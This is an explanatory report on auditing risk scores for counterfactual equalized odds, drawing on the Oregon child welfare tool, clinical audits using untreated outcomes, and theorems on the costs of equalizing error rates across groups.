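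European designers also need permission to use the data. The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception for developers of high-risk systems who strictly need such data to detect and correct bias. One condition is that they delete the data once they have corrected the bias. That condition suits a method that uses race to audit or train a score, but fits badly with flips that require each person's race every time the score runs.

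One way around the problem is to use group membership in training but not afterward, as FADE can. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* argues that such models may still use group membership indirectly, through related variables. Suppose the imaginary ward wants to flag more men but can't use sex. A model could add points for height, but then tall women would get extra alerts and short men would miss out, although height has nothing to do with how ill they are. The model would comply with a ban on using sex, but it would treat individual patients less sensibly than openly setting different thresholds for men and women would.

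*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) derives the most accurate classifiers under several ordinary fairness criteria, and these also use a different threshold for each group. The paper offers other methods for designers who can't use group membership at prediction time. These methods use less information, so they can't be more accurate than the group-specific rule and will usually be less accurate.

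### An adjusted score in use

Mishler and colleagues, and Mishler and Kennedy, tested their methods only on simulations and past records. No agency is publicly known to have adjusted a score already in use to meet counterfactual equalized odds. The closest case is a child welfare tool in Oregon, whose designers used different thresholds by race to balance ordinary error rates.

Oregon's Department of Human Services modeled its Safety at Screening Tool on Allegheny County's tool. For each child named in a report of abuse or neglect, hotline workers saw two scores from 1 to 4. One estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years if the agency investigated. The other estimated the chance of a later investigation if it did not. The designers searched for separate thresholds for each racial and ethnic group instead of using random flips. They wanted thresholds that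 balanced the error rates, kept the tool accurate and stayed close to the original ones.

The published results for the removal score include these error rates:

| Children | False positive rate, before → after | False negative rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Native American | 0.34 → 0.27 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| Black | 0.15 → 0.21 | 0.36 → 0.29 |
| All | 0.17 → 0.21 | 0.33 → 0.29 |

Before the correction, the false positive rate for Native American children was more than twice the rate for Black children. The correction closed most of that gap and reduced accuracy only from 81% to 79%. But the gap closed partly because the tool wrongly labeled more Black children as high risk.

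These are recorded error rates, not counterfactual ones. The designers trained the removal score only on reports that the agency had investigated, so it predicts what happens with treatment. They trained the other score only on reports that the agency had not investigated, so it was much closer to an estimate of Y⁰. However, they defined errors by whether the harm showed up later in the records. The simulation by Coston and colleagues showed that balancing recorded error rates can create gaps in the counterfactual ones, and Oregon's figures can't rule that out.

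The tool was in use for about three and a half years. According to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*, 11 screeners began using it in December 2018, and by July 2019 about 90% of the staff at the new statewide hotline had trained on it. Ho and Burke (2022), in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, reported that the agency would stop using it at the end of June 2022 and adopt a different screening process, which officials said would make decisions more racially equitable. A spokesman told Willamette Week that the tool's "fairness correction" was meant to correct biases in the data, but the agency did not say publicly whether it had worked.

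Oregon staff also corrected a second tool, which predicted whether children in foster care could safely return to their families. In *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, Purdy and Glass (2020) explain that a group including caseworkers, foster parents and former foster youth chose equalized odds as the goal. Purdy and Glass also wrote that the only fairness correction of a child welfare tool outside Oregon had been an academic illustration. Oregon later paused its pilot of the second tool because of inadequate data, and in 2022 the agency did not expect to resume it soon.

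## Auditing a clinical score before and after it is used

Oregon's hotline staff decided once whether to investigate a report, but medical treatment rarely depends on a single decision. A doctor may see a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack, prescribe nothing, and then start her on a statin (a drug that lowers cholesterol) three years later. Statisticians sometimes call this *treatment drop-in*. Before estimating the patient's untreated outcome, an auditor must decide what "untreated" means for someone who starts treatment partway through the ten years.

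### Three meanings of "untreated"

- *Never treated:* the patient takes no statin at any point in the ten years.
- *Not treated now:* the patient gets no statin today, but doctors may start one later, as they usually would.
- *Treated as usual:* doctors do whatever they normally do, from today onward.

The third gives the recorded outcome, so an auditor who uses it gets ordinary error rates. The table shows four imaginary patients, all flagged as high risk. If patient 1 got no statin today, her doctor would not review her again until year 3.

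| Flagged patient | Usual course | Course with no statin at all | Never treated | Not treated now | Treated as usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Statin today, no heart attack | Heart attack in year 2 | Correct | Correct | False positive |
| 2 | Statin from year 3, no heart attack | Heart attack in year 6 | Correct | False positive | False positive |
| 3 | No statin, heart attack in year 4 | The same | Correct | Correct | Correct |
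| 4 | No statin, no heart attack | The same | False positive | False positive | False positive |

The same four flags include one, two or three false positives, depending on the baseline.

The choice of baseline can also decide whether a flag passes, as with the court's text reminders. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each include 200 who would have a heart attack if they never took a statin. In both groups the flag catches 150 of those 200 and selects 80 of the other 800, so it satisfies counterfactual equalized odds under the first baseline. Nobody gets a statin on the day of the score. Doctors later prescribe one to some of the flagged patients, which prevents 60 heart attacks in the first group and 20 in the second. Under "not treated now," the false positive rate is 16% in the first group (140 of 860) and 12% in the second (100 of 820). The flag also misses 36% of the patients who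 would have a heart attack in the first group (50 of 140) and 28% in the second (50 of 180). The flag now appears less accurate in the first group because that group's follow-up care prevented more heart attacks.

The right baseline depends on the decision. Boyer and colleagues describe US guidelines that recommend statins for certain patients if their risk without statins exceeds 7.5%. The baseline for that decision is "never treated." A doctor choosing between starting a drug today and waiting until the next visit needs the risk under "not treated now," but that risk depends on later care, so estimates of it go out of date when that care changes. "Treated as usual" suits a hospital forecasting how many beds it will need.

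### Following patients until they leave the plan

Few patients' records match a plan such as "no statin for ten years" from start to finish. Checking the score only on those that do has the same bias as checking it only on untreated patients. It also over-represents early heart attacks relative to later ones, because a patient who has a heart attack in year 1 has usually had no time to leave the plan, while one who would have had it in year 6 may well have started a statin by then. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, also use records that match the plan for only part of the time.

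1. Choose the plan.
2. Follow each patient for as long as their treatment matches it. When they depart from it, stop counting their follow-up, which statisticians call *censoring*. Patient 2 in the table contributes three years.
3. At each visit, estimate every remaining patient's chance of staying on the plan, given their medical history up to that visit.
4. Multiply those chances together and weight the patient by the inverse. Someone with a 90% chance of staying off statins at the first visit and a 50% chance at the second gets a weight of 1/(0.9 × 0.5), or about 2.2.
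5. Calculate the score's performance in the reweighted data.

Keogh and van Geloven use the weights to measure calibration, ranking and overall error. The same weights would give the error rates that counterfactual equalized odds compares. If w is a patient's weight when she comes to harm or reaches the end of follow-up, then for group a

cFPR(a) = Σ wS(1 − Y) / Σ w(1 − Y)

cFNR(a) = Σ w(1 − S)Y / Σ wY

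where the sums cover members of the group who stayed on the plan until that time. Patients who drop out for other reasons, such as moving away, need a further weight.

The assumption of no unmeasured confounding must now hold at every visit. An auditor therefore needs updated records of whatever prompts doctors to start treatment, not just the values from the day of the score. When Keogh and van Geloven deliberately left out the later values in one set of simulations, the estimated ratio of observed to predicted harm under "never treated" was too low by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.15 when the weights ignored those patient characteristics entirely.

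The main application used records of 43,190 people who joined the US liver transplant waiting list between 2014 and 2019. The harm was death, or removal from the list because of worsening health, within three years. The models were fitted on 70% of the data and tested on the rest. The average predicted risk was 54.1% with no transplant now or later, and 11.7% with a transplant now.

| Test of the no-transplant predictions | Reweighted | Only records that matched the plan |
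|---|---|---|
| Observed harm divided by predicted harm | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| C-index | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Scaled Brier score | 67% | 18% |

The *C-index* is the chance that, of two people, the model gives the higher risk to the one who comes to harm sooner. The *scaled Brier score* is the percentage by which the model's squared error is lower than the error from giving everyone the average risk. The shortcut barely changed the C-index, but it would have made a useful model look poor overall. The C-index for predictions of risk with a transplant was only 0.56, so the model was much better at identifying who would die without a transplant than who would do badly with one.

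In almost half of the test records (24,439 of 49,966), the person departed from the no-transplant plan by receiving a liver. Keogh and van Geloven reported no results by sex or ethnicity. An audit by ethnicity would have had far less data for Black and Asian candidates, who accounted for 8% and 4% of the test records.

Boyer and colleagues tested the idea on statins, with 4,149 participants in a US heart study. They compared an ordinary risk model with one designed to predict risk without statins. Against recorded outcomes, the ordinary model had the lower mean squared error (0.069, against 0.072). In the doubly robust estimate for a population that never took statins, the ordinary model had the higher error (0.090, against 0.087), though that difference is smaller than either estimate's standard error. Two other methods put the ordinary model's error in that population at 0.086 and 0.109.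 The three estimates should agree if the models behind them are right, so Boyer and colleagues suspect that at least one was wrong. They also didn't know exactly when participants had started statins, so they picked a random month between two examinations, and this guess determined when they stopped counting a participant's follow-up.

### Small and overlapping groups

A score can have similar error rates for men and women, and for Black and white patients, yet do badly for one combination of the two. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *FairLogue*, show how much a separate check of each trait can hide. Their model predicted which of 3,880 glaucoma patients would have surgery within six months. These are the shares of surgery patients that it caught in the test data:

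| | Women | Men | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| White | 78% | 45% | 61% |
| Both | 72% | 56% | |

The gap is 8 points by race and 17 by sex (calculated before rounding), but 33 between white women and white men. These gaps are based on recorded outcomes. The *FairLogue* software includes a version of Wastvedt and colleagues' untreated-outcome method, but Souligne and Subbian did not use it in the glaucoma example.

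Wastvedt and colleagues did use untreated outcomes when they audited the COVID-19 score at a Midwestern health system. The treatment was transfer to a hospital reserved for COVID-19 patients. Scores of 0.15 or more, roughly the top fifth, counted as high risk. Combining two age bands (54 and under, 55 and over) with three racial categories gave six groups, or 15 pairs to compare.

The audit shuffled the group labels among patients many times and compared the real gaps with the gaps after each shuffle. The *u-value* is the share of shuffles in which the real gap exceeds the shuffled one by more than a chosen tolerance. A value near 0 is evidence that the score is within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 points, the u-values for the average gap and the largest gap were both large, so the score did not pass. Most of the difference was between older and younger patients, with smaller differences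 by race within each age band.

This result is harder to interpret because the score's developers designed it to predict intensive care, mechanical ventilation or death, whereas the audit counted readmission or death within 30 days. Some of the score's apparent errors may be correct predictions of the outcome it was designed for.

A later study of small subgroups by the same researchers replaced the catch-all racial category with separate groups. It used data from 3,649 patients and the estimator described earlier, which starts from the error rate for everyone.

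| Group | Share of patients | Estimate of the share in need whom the score missed |
|---|---|---|
| White | 74.1% | Slightly more precise than with the older method |
| Black | 13.9% | Much more precise |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6.3% | Very different under the two methods |
| Asian | 4.2% | Very different under the two methods |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.5% | 95% interval from 0 to 100% |

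The last group had about 55 people. The older method estimated that the score missed everyone in the group who was in need, and it gave no interval. The new method shows the uncertainty, but its interval runs from 0 to 100% and so gives no information about the true rate. The researchers also tried to borrow from the records of 8,449 other patients. The method weights outside records by how well they fit, and it gave these a weight of 0.4%.

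Suppose a flag misses 25% of the patients in need in each of two groups. To estimate the difference between the groups' miss rates to within 5 percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 580 untreated patients in each group who came to harm. If one in ten untreated patients comes to harm, that means about 5,800 untreated patients per group, and more if the patients are weighted unequally. Most hospitals could not audit their smaller groups to this standard without pooling records with other hospitals that use the same score.

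A score may do worst in groups that no one thought to check. Neher and Wolfson search for such groups with an *unfairness tree*. The algorithm splits patients by the characteristic along which predictions and estimated untreated outcomes diverge most, then repeats this within each part. It can also search for differences in the counterfactual true positive rate, one of the two rates that counterfactual equalized odds requires to be equal across groups.

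They applied it to 30,510 heart attack patients from a trial in the early 1990s that randomly assigned them to different clot-dissolving drugs. Y⁰ was death within 30 days on the older drug, streptokinase. Six risk models looked about equally good overall, but the trees identified large groups for whom the models did not work well. One model underestimated risk for 5,013 patients outside the US who had no earlier cardiovascular disease and took a long time to get relief. Age, sex, blood pressure and signs of heart failure affected performance in most of the models. Random assignment makes this audit unusually credible, because doctors did not choose who got which drug. However, the groups were found by searching, so they need to be checked in new data, and the researchers had fitted the six models themselves for the audit.

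The study is therefore more a test of a method than an audit of a score in use, but it appears to be the only clinical study from 2025 or 2026 that checks fairness against outcomes under a baseline treatment. Two others use "counterfactual" in a different sense. *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing tool, shifts variables that stand in for group membership, and *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times* hypothetically changes emergency patients' sex, race or insurance status. Fairness checks of any kind have been scarce. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviewed 45 prominent papers on heart disease and COVID-19 models from a late-2023 search, and none had evaluated a fairness metric. The COVID-19 score may be the only clinical score in real use for which researchers have published error rates measured against untreated outcomes.

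### What disappears after launch

On the imaginary ward from the first section, the team gives the extra response to every flagged patient and nobody else. Before launch, some patients with high scores went without the extra response, and the auditor could learn from them. Now that there are no such patients, a risk model will still estimate what would have happened to flagged patients without the response, but only by extrapolating from patients with low scores.

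The charts do put bounds on how many patients would have deteriorated without treatment. Of the 230 flagged women, 50 deteriorated despite treatment, so if treatment never causes deterioration, between 50 and 230 would have deteriorated without it. Of the 770 unflagged women, 50 deteriorated. The same reasoning applies to the men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and deteriorated despite treatment | 50 of 230 | 30 of 118 |
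| Not flagged, and deteriorated | 50 of 770 | 30 of 282 |
| Possible counterfactual false negative rate | 18% to 50% | 20% to 50% |
| Possible counterfactual false positive rate | 0% to 20% | 0% to 26% |

The true rates are 25% and 10% for both sexes, but these ranges are also consistent with large gaps between them in either direction. The top of each range is the ordinary error rate, which would be the true rate if treatment had rescued nobody.

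### Scores that cause the outcomes they predict

A score can keep predicting well and still harm patients, so checking its accuracy is not enough. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) give a hypothetical example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A cancer center wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life because of its side effects. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumor grows, and reserves the treatment for patients with the longest expected survival. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

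To see what happens to the model's measured accuracy, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and everyone received radiotherapy before the model was in use.

| | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumors, alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Fast-growing tumors, alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet the model looks more accurate than before because it predicted that patients with fast-growing tumors would do badly. Measuring errors against Y⁰ would not reveal the problem, because these patients do have a worse outlook without radiotherapy and the model ranks untreated risk correctly. The fault is in the rule that withholds treatment from them, and an auditor would find it only by looking at how patients fared.

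The opposite can happen too. As with the septic shock score, successful treatment can make a model look inaccurate, and a hospital might then withdraw a score that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in each case:

| Who got treatment before | Rule after launch | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Treat patients at high risk of harm | Harmful | Beneficial |
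| Everybody | Treat only patients at high risk of harm | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Nobody | Treat patients with a good outlook | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Everybody | Treat only patients with a good outlook | Harmful | Beneficial |

This table assumes a very simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. Few real wards are like that, so I would not use the table to judge a particular score, but it is enough to show that a rise in accuracy can mean different things.

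Calibration is also an unreliable test. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a score can be well calibrated both before and after launch only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only for patients whom treatment doesn't affect. A hospital that checks whether a score stays well calibrated is therefore, in effect, checking that the score has not changed patients' outcomes. They also found that guidance from US and European medicines regulators still centered on predictive performance.

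### Recovering untreated outcomes

The simplest remedy is for the hospital to run the score for some months before launch, storing the results and showing them to nobody. Every patient gets ordinary care, so every outcome occurs under the ward's baseline, and the auditor can calculate counterfactual error rates directly. Patients lose nothing except an earlier launch, which matters if the score saves lives. The hospital must also protect the stored data. The main weakness, as with any older records, is that patients and their ordinary care change over time.

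After launch, a hospital can randomize alerts for patients who score near the threshold. Suppose 80 of the 230 flagged women score just high enough to trigger an alert, and the hospital suppresses a random half of those alerts. If 16 of the 40 women without an alert deteriorate, about 32 of the 80 would have deteriorated without one. Suppose also that 40 of the other 150 flagged women deteriorate despite treatment. The possible range for the women's false negative rate then shrinks from 18–50% to 22–41%, before allowing for chance. The remaining uncertainty comes from those 150 higher-scoring women, and suppressing their alerts would be very hard to defend.

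Randomizing is easier to justify near the threshold, where the benefit of the alert is most in doubt. Patients whose alerts are suppressed still receive ordinary care, and nurses can still act on what they see. An ethics committee should still approve the plan and be able to stop it early. To learn as much about a small group as a large one, the hospital would have to suppress a larger share of the small group's alerts, which would place more of the risk on the people the audit is supposed to protect.

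Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer a *cluster randomized trial*, which gives the score to some randomly chosen caregivers and not to others. Its main purpose is to test whether patients do better when caregivers have the score, which error rates can't establish. If the hospital also computes hidden scores for the other caregivers' patients, those patients provide baseline outcomes at every level of risk. The trial provides the best evidence available, but once it has shown a clear benefit, the hospital can no longer justify withholding the score to continue the audit. Comparing outcomes before and after launch is cheaper but provides much weaker evidence, since other policies may have changed at the same time.

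A ward could learn without an experiment by studying the patients of a doctor who responds to few alerts, provided that the rota assigns patients more or less at random. The earlier example of the hotline screener who investigated few calls works the same way. This doesn't require anyone to withhold care for research, but it depends on uneven practice, which a hospital should normally try to reduce. If managers suspect that a doctor is harming patients by ignoring alerts, they can't let her continue just because the data are useful. The method also fails if every doctor responds to the highest scores.

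A hospital should run the score silently first in any case, because it can't do so once the score is in use. If it then introduces the score ward by ward in random order, the wards still waiting can serve as the comparison. Randomizing near the threshold is worth considering once the silent results are out of date.

### What an audit report should state

- **Score:** the version, the threshold, and the dates of the records.
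- **Baseline:** whether "untreated" means never treated or not treated now, over what period, and what ordinary care included.
- **Outcome:** the harm counted, whether it is the harm the score was built to predict, and whether staff were equally likely to record it in every group.
- **Treatment:** how accurately the records date it, and how many patients in each group stayed on the baseline plan to the end.
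- **Groups:** how the hospital recorded membership, which combinations the auditor checked, which the auditor merged or left out, and whether the auditor chose them in advance or found them in the data.
- **Counts:** for each group, the number of untreated patients who came to harm and the number of those whom the flag missed, with the matching figures for patients who stayed well.
- **Results:** both counterfactual error rates for each group and the gaps between groups, all with intervals, next to the ordinary rates and a tolerance fixed beforehand.
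- **Assumptions:** the variables used for adjustment, the largest weights, any patients excluded for lack of overlap, and how much hidden confounding would change the verdict.
- **Use of the score:** whether clinicians could see it during the period, what share of flagged patients they treated in each group, and where the untreated outcomes came from.
- **Monitoring:** treatment rates and patient outcomes by group since launch, the date of the next audit, and the changes in care that would bring it forward.

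## What enforcing the criterion costs

Counterfactual error rates can differ between groups even when the score estimates every patient's risk correctly. Closing such a gap has a downside, which is easy to quantify in an invented example.

A hypothetical hospital knows each patient's untreated risk exactly and treats everyone above 50%. That threshold is right if helping a patient who needs treatment is worth twice the cost of each treatment.

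| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at 10% risk (untreated) | 500 | 800 |
| Patients at 60% risk (treated) | 500 | 200 |
| Would come to harm untreated | 350 | 200 |
| Share of those whom the hospital treats | 300 (86%) | 120 (60%) |
| Would be fine untreated | 650 | 800 |
| Share of those whom the hospital treats | 200 (31%) | 80 (10%) |

The hospital applies the same standard to every patient, but true positive rates differ between groups by 26 percentage points and false positive rates by 21 points.

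To equalize the true positive rates alone, the hospital could leave 150 of the high-risk patients in group A untreated, 90 of whom would come to harm. Or it could treat 514 of the low-risk patients in group B, only 51 of whom need it. To equalize the false positive rates too, it must do some of each, unless it treats everyone or no one. The best option is to treat 386 of the 500 high-risk patients in group A, all 200 in group B, and 122 of the 800 low-risk patients in group B, choosing the 386 and the 122 at random. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 66% and a false positive rate of 24%. The hospital treats 708 patients instead of 700, but only 364 of them need treatment, down from 420.

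### Infra-marginality

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) calls this the problem of *infra-marginality*. Whether a rule holds everyone to the same standard depends on what happens at the margin, here the 50% threshold. Error rates also depend on how many people in each group are far above or below that threshold, so a single threshold will usually produce different error rates for groups with different mixes of risk.

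Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) added an example from diabetes screening in an expanded version with the same title. A blood test doesn't change whether someone already has diabetes, so recorded and untreated outcomes are the same. They estimated risk from a survey of about 15,000 US adults and applied a recommendation to screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk. That rule would screen 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of white Americans without it, because a larger share of Asian Americans have risks above the threshold. Closing the gap would require a higher threshold for Asian patients and a lower one for white patients. Some Asian patients would then miss a test they should have, and some white patients would get one they don't need.

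Corbett-Davies and Goel made a similar calculation for violent rearrests in the COMPAS data. If a court should detain everyone with at least a 25% risk, equalizing false positive rates would require thresholds of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper's text swaps these two numbers, but its discussion only makes sense with them as given here.) The court would then release some Black defendants while detaining some white defendants who were less dangerous.

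Differences in risk between groups don't always cause this problem. On the imaginary ward from the first section, men were at higher risk than women, but the flag had the same error rates for both. About 65% of the flagged women and 76% of the flagged men would deteriorate without treatment. A hospital that treated everyone whose risk of deteriorating was above 50% would therefore treat exactly the flagged patients, and requiring equal error rates would not make its decisions worse.

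The problem doesn't arise in this ward because, among patients with the same untreated outcome, the flag's warning signs are equally common in both sexes. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) considers six ways in which groups can differ. The best possible model is guaranteed equal error rates in only one of them, which matches this ward, and only if the model doesn't use group membership. Even here, a hospital that knew patients' sex and treated everyone whose risk was above 70% would treat the flagged men but not the flagged women.

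### The conflict with calibration

In the example with groups A and B, the score is calibrated because it gives every patient their true risk. A calibrated score can rarely also have equal error rates across groups (see the first section).

Let *p* be the share of a group who would come to harm untreated. If the score is calibrated, the scores in the group add up to the number of people who would come to harm. Let *H* be the average score among those people and *F* the average among everyone else. For a group of *N* people,

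Np = NpH + N(1 − p)F

which rearranges to

F = p/(1 − p) × (1 − H)

*F* and 1 − *H* are the generalized counterfactual false positive and false negative rates defined in the first section. They are 0.25 and 0.47 in group A, and 0.15 and 0.60 in group B. The equation fixes the ratio of the two rates at a value that depends on *p*. If *p* differs between two groups, both rates can match across the groups only if they are all zero, which requires a perfect score.

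Corbett-Davies and Goel credit the general proof to the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues.

Under the hospital's equalized rule, 60% of the treated patients in group A need treatment, compared with 41% in group B. So a nurse who learned that the rule had selected a patient would also need to know the patient's group to judge how much danger the patient is in.

### A theorem about almost every population

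The size of the loss in these examples depends on the numbers, but Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that some loss is almost unavoidable when an institution can say yes to only a limited share of people. For almost every population, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds is *strongly Pareto dominated*, which means there is another policy within the same limit that every decision maker in a broad family would prefer.

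Their main example is a college with a limited number of places. Each member of the admissions committee assigns a value to admitting an applicant and judges a policy by the total value of the applicants it admits. Members may use different values, but they must agree on whether admitting a given applicant does any good and on how applicants within each group rank. For example, they might all use values of the form

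u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant is in the target group)

where *x* is the applicant's record and λ is at least zero. Members who care more about diversity have a larger λ. But given two applicants from the same group, all of them prefer the one who is more likely to graduate.

A policy that is not dominated must admit applicants within each group in order of their chance of graduating, down to some threshold. Suppose a policy admits someone with a 40% chance of graduating and rejects someone from the same group with a 70% chance. Swapping them adds 0.3 expected graduates and leaves diversity unchanged. The college can then give up part of that gain to admit more applicants from the target group, and end up with more graduates and more diversity.

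The proof has three steps.

1. **Find the only candidate.** Among applicants who would graduate, equal admission rates mean that the threshold for one group determines the threshold for the other. The number of places then fixes both. At most one policy can satisfy the criterion without being dominated.
2. **Change the population slightly.** The criterion also requires equal admission rates among applicants who would not graduate. The researchers move some of those applicants from one side of a threshold to the other, in ways that leave the candidate policy the same. Nearly every such change makes the admission rates unequal, so the candidate fails.
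3. **Combine the results.** Repeating this for every population shows that the exceptions are negligible overall.

If there are finitely many kinds of applicant, a population is a list of proportions that add up to one. "Almost every" population then means all of these lists except a set that has no volume, just as a line has no area in a square. A list drawn at random from a smooth distribution would be an exception with probability zero. The paper uses a version of this idea that also works for infinitely many kinds of applicant. Exceptions exist, such as a population in which two groups have identical distributions of risk.

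Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain the result by counting thresholds and conditions. With two groups, the college can choose two thresholds but must meet three conditions: the number of places and two equal error rates. With five groups, it has five thresholds and nine conditions. A criterion that equalizes only one error rate adds just one condition with two groups, so a policy can sometimes satisfy it without being dominated. Equal opportunity is such a criterion, so the theorem may not apply to it. That is a reason to prefer it if one kind of error matters far more than the other, but it can still harm patients, such as the 150 in group A who go untreated.

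Nilforoshan and colleagues condition on Y¹, but their result extends to Y⁰. That result is separate from their lottery theorem about counterfactual fairness.

### The simulated college

Nilforoshan and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 100,000 hypothetical applicants to a college that had places for half of them. A third of the applicants belonged to the target group, whose members had fewer educational opportunities and so, on average, were less prepared and had lower test scores. The college knew only each applicant's race and test score. The researchers set λ to 1/4, so admitting a student from the target group was worth as much as raising someone's chance of graduating by 25 percentage points.

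They then calculated the best policy that satisfied counterfactual equalized odds. Another policy would have produced more graduates and admitted more students from the target group, which the criterion was meant to protect. In a larger simulation with one million applicants and places for a quarter of them, Corbett-Davies and colleagues mapped all the policies that satisfied the criterion and found that every one was dominated.

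These results don't show how much a real college would lose, because the researchers invented the equations linking race, preparation and test scores. The theorem doesn't show the size of the loss either, because a policy is strongly dominated even if the alternative would produce only a tiny fraction of one more graduate.

### How far the theorem reaches

Nilforoshan and colleagues prove similar results for ordinary equalized odds and principal fairness, so the result for counterfactual equalized odds is not a reason to prefer the ordinary version. The difficulty comes from requiring several rates to be equal at once, whichever outcome defines them.

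The theorem requires exact equality, but Mishler and colleagues allow a tolerance. Corbett-Davies and colleagues say the spirit of their critique also applies to approximate equality. The example with groups A and B supports them, but it also shows how much a tolerance can help. In the table, the net benefit is the number of patients in need whom the hospital treats, minus half the total number it treats. Each row shows the best policy within the limit, and all the policies treat the 200 high-risk patients in group B.

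| Largest gap allowed in either rate | High-risk A patients treated | Low-risk B patients treated | Patients in need treated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 500 | 0 | 420 | 70.0 |
| 10 points | 325 | 0 | 315 | 52.5 |
| 5 points | 335 | 50 | 326 | 33.5 |
| 0 | 386 | 122 | 364 | 9.7 |

Requiring exact equality removes 86% of the benefit, while allowing a 10-point difference removes a quarter of it. These percentages are high partly because patients at 60% risk are just above the threshold, so treating them does little net good on average. Real losses can be much smaller, as Mishler and Kennedy found when they combined several scores.

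The theorem also concerns decisions, but many scores only inform them. If judges often depart from a score, equalizing its error rates may barely change whom they detain, which limits both the harm and the benefit of enforcing the criterion. Adjusting a score can also do harm that the theorem doesn't cover, by giving the judge worse information.

The assumption that decision makers agree on rankings within each group is more restrictive than it looks. In the earlier example of a ward with frail patients and patients with infections, a doctor who wants to treat those at highest risk and one who wants to prevent the most deteriorations would rank patients in opposite orders, so the theorem doesn't apply to a committee that includes both.

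The theorem also leaves out anyone who values equal error rates for their own sake. A hospital board member might believe that patients in need should have the same chance of treatment in both groups, even if fewer get it overall. The theorem can't show that she is wrong, because it assumes that a policy's value is just the total value of treating the people it selects. But she would have to defend taking treatment away from 20 of every 100 patients in need in group A so that 6 of every 100 in group B could gain it.

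There is a little evidence on what people think about such gaps. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 85 people rated hypothetical systems that detect cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on the first race was 88% accurate, and one trained only on the second was 78% accurate. Participants then rated three systems for use with both races. One was 88% accurate for each race, one was 83% accurate for each, and one was 88% accurate for the first race and 78% for the second. Participants preferred equal accuracy when the separate models were equally accurate or when they didn't know the models' accuracy. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate the system that kept the difference as fairer.

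The study suggests that people don't treat every gap as unfair, but it measured accuracy rather than error rates, and many participants came from technical circles. The paper's abstract and introduction also seem inconsistent about how unequal amounts of training data affected the ratings, so the study is a poor guide on that point.

The theorem also assumes that the committee's values stay fixed while the population varies. But a committee may care about test scores only because they predict graduation, and then its values depend on the population. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove the result in this case for two groups whose chances of graduating follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves. They expect it to hold more widely, but say a general proof remains an open problem.

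The theorem also assumes that people's values are spread smoothly, with no large clusters at a single value. Groups A and B violate this assumption because each has only two levels of risk. If treatments were scarce and even low-risk patients benefited somewhat, a board that strongly favored group B could reasonably choose the equalized policy. A coarse score, such as a yes-or-no flag, can create similar exceptions.

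### Choosing policies by their outcomes

Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraint and have institutions choose policies by their expected outcomes. A college would estimate how many graduates each feasible policy would produce and how many students it would admit from each group. It would then discard the dominated policies and debate the rest. Members who value diversity could say how much they value it instead of relying on a fairness criterion to produce it.

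Corbett-Davies and colleagues illustrate this with a program that gives extra support to patients with complex medical needs. Their artificial data closely mirror the records of about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients at an academic hospital. The program had room for about 1,000 patients, and a model predicted which patients would be in the most expensive tenth.

| Policy | High-cost patients enrolled | Black patients enrolled |
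|---|---|---|
| Enroll those most likely to have high costs | 758 | 205 |
| Also require equal false negative rates | 747 | 113 |

Black patients were more likely to have high costs, so the first policy missed a smaller share of high-cost Black patients than of high-cost white patients. To equalize these shares, the program had to require a higher risk score for Black patients. This enrolled only 11 fewer high-cost patients, but it moved 92 places from Black patients to white patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, equalizing the shares instead gave Black patients more places.

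The example shows why we shouldn't assume that equal error rates help a disadvantaged group. It isn't a direct test of counterfactual equalized odds, because it uses recorded costs and equalizes only one rate. Cost was also the wrong outcome to predict. Black patients had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same predicted cost, probably because they had worse access to care. A better policy would start with a better measure of need, with or without a fairness criterion.

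Corbett-Davies and colleagues would go further and enroll the patients the program would help most. In a simple model, this benefit appeared almost unrelated to a patient's number of chronic conditions (correlation 0.05). But ranking patients by benefit requires estimating Y¹ as well as Y⁰, so someone who rejects the criterion because Y⁰ is hard to estimate has even more reason to worry about this alternative.

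Some reasonable goals can't be evaluated even with perfect separate data on outcomes with treatment and outcomes without it. For example, many doctors think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) explains that a loss that reflects this view depends on the joint distribution of the two outcomes, which even a large trial generally can't reveal, as with principal fairness. A hospital that counts only how many patients come to harm avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish causing harm from failing to prevent it.

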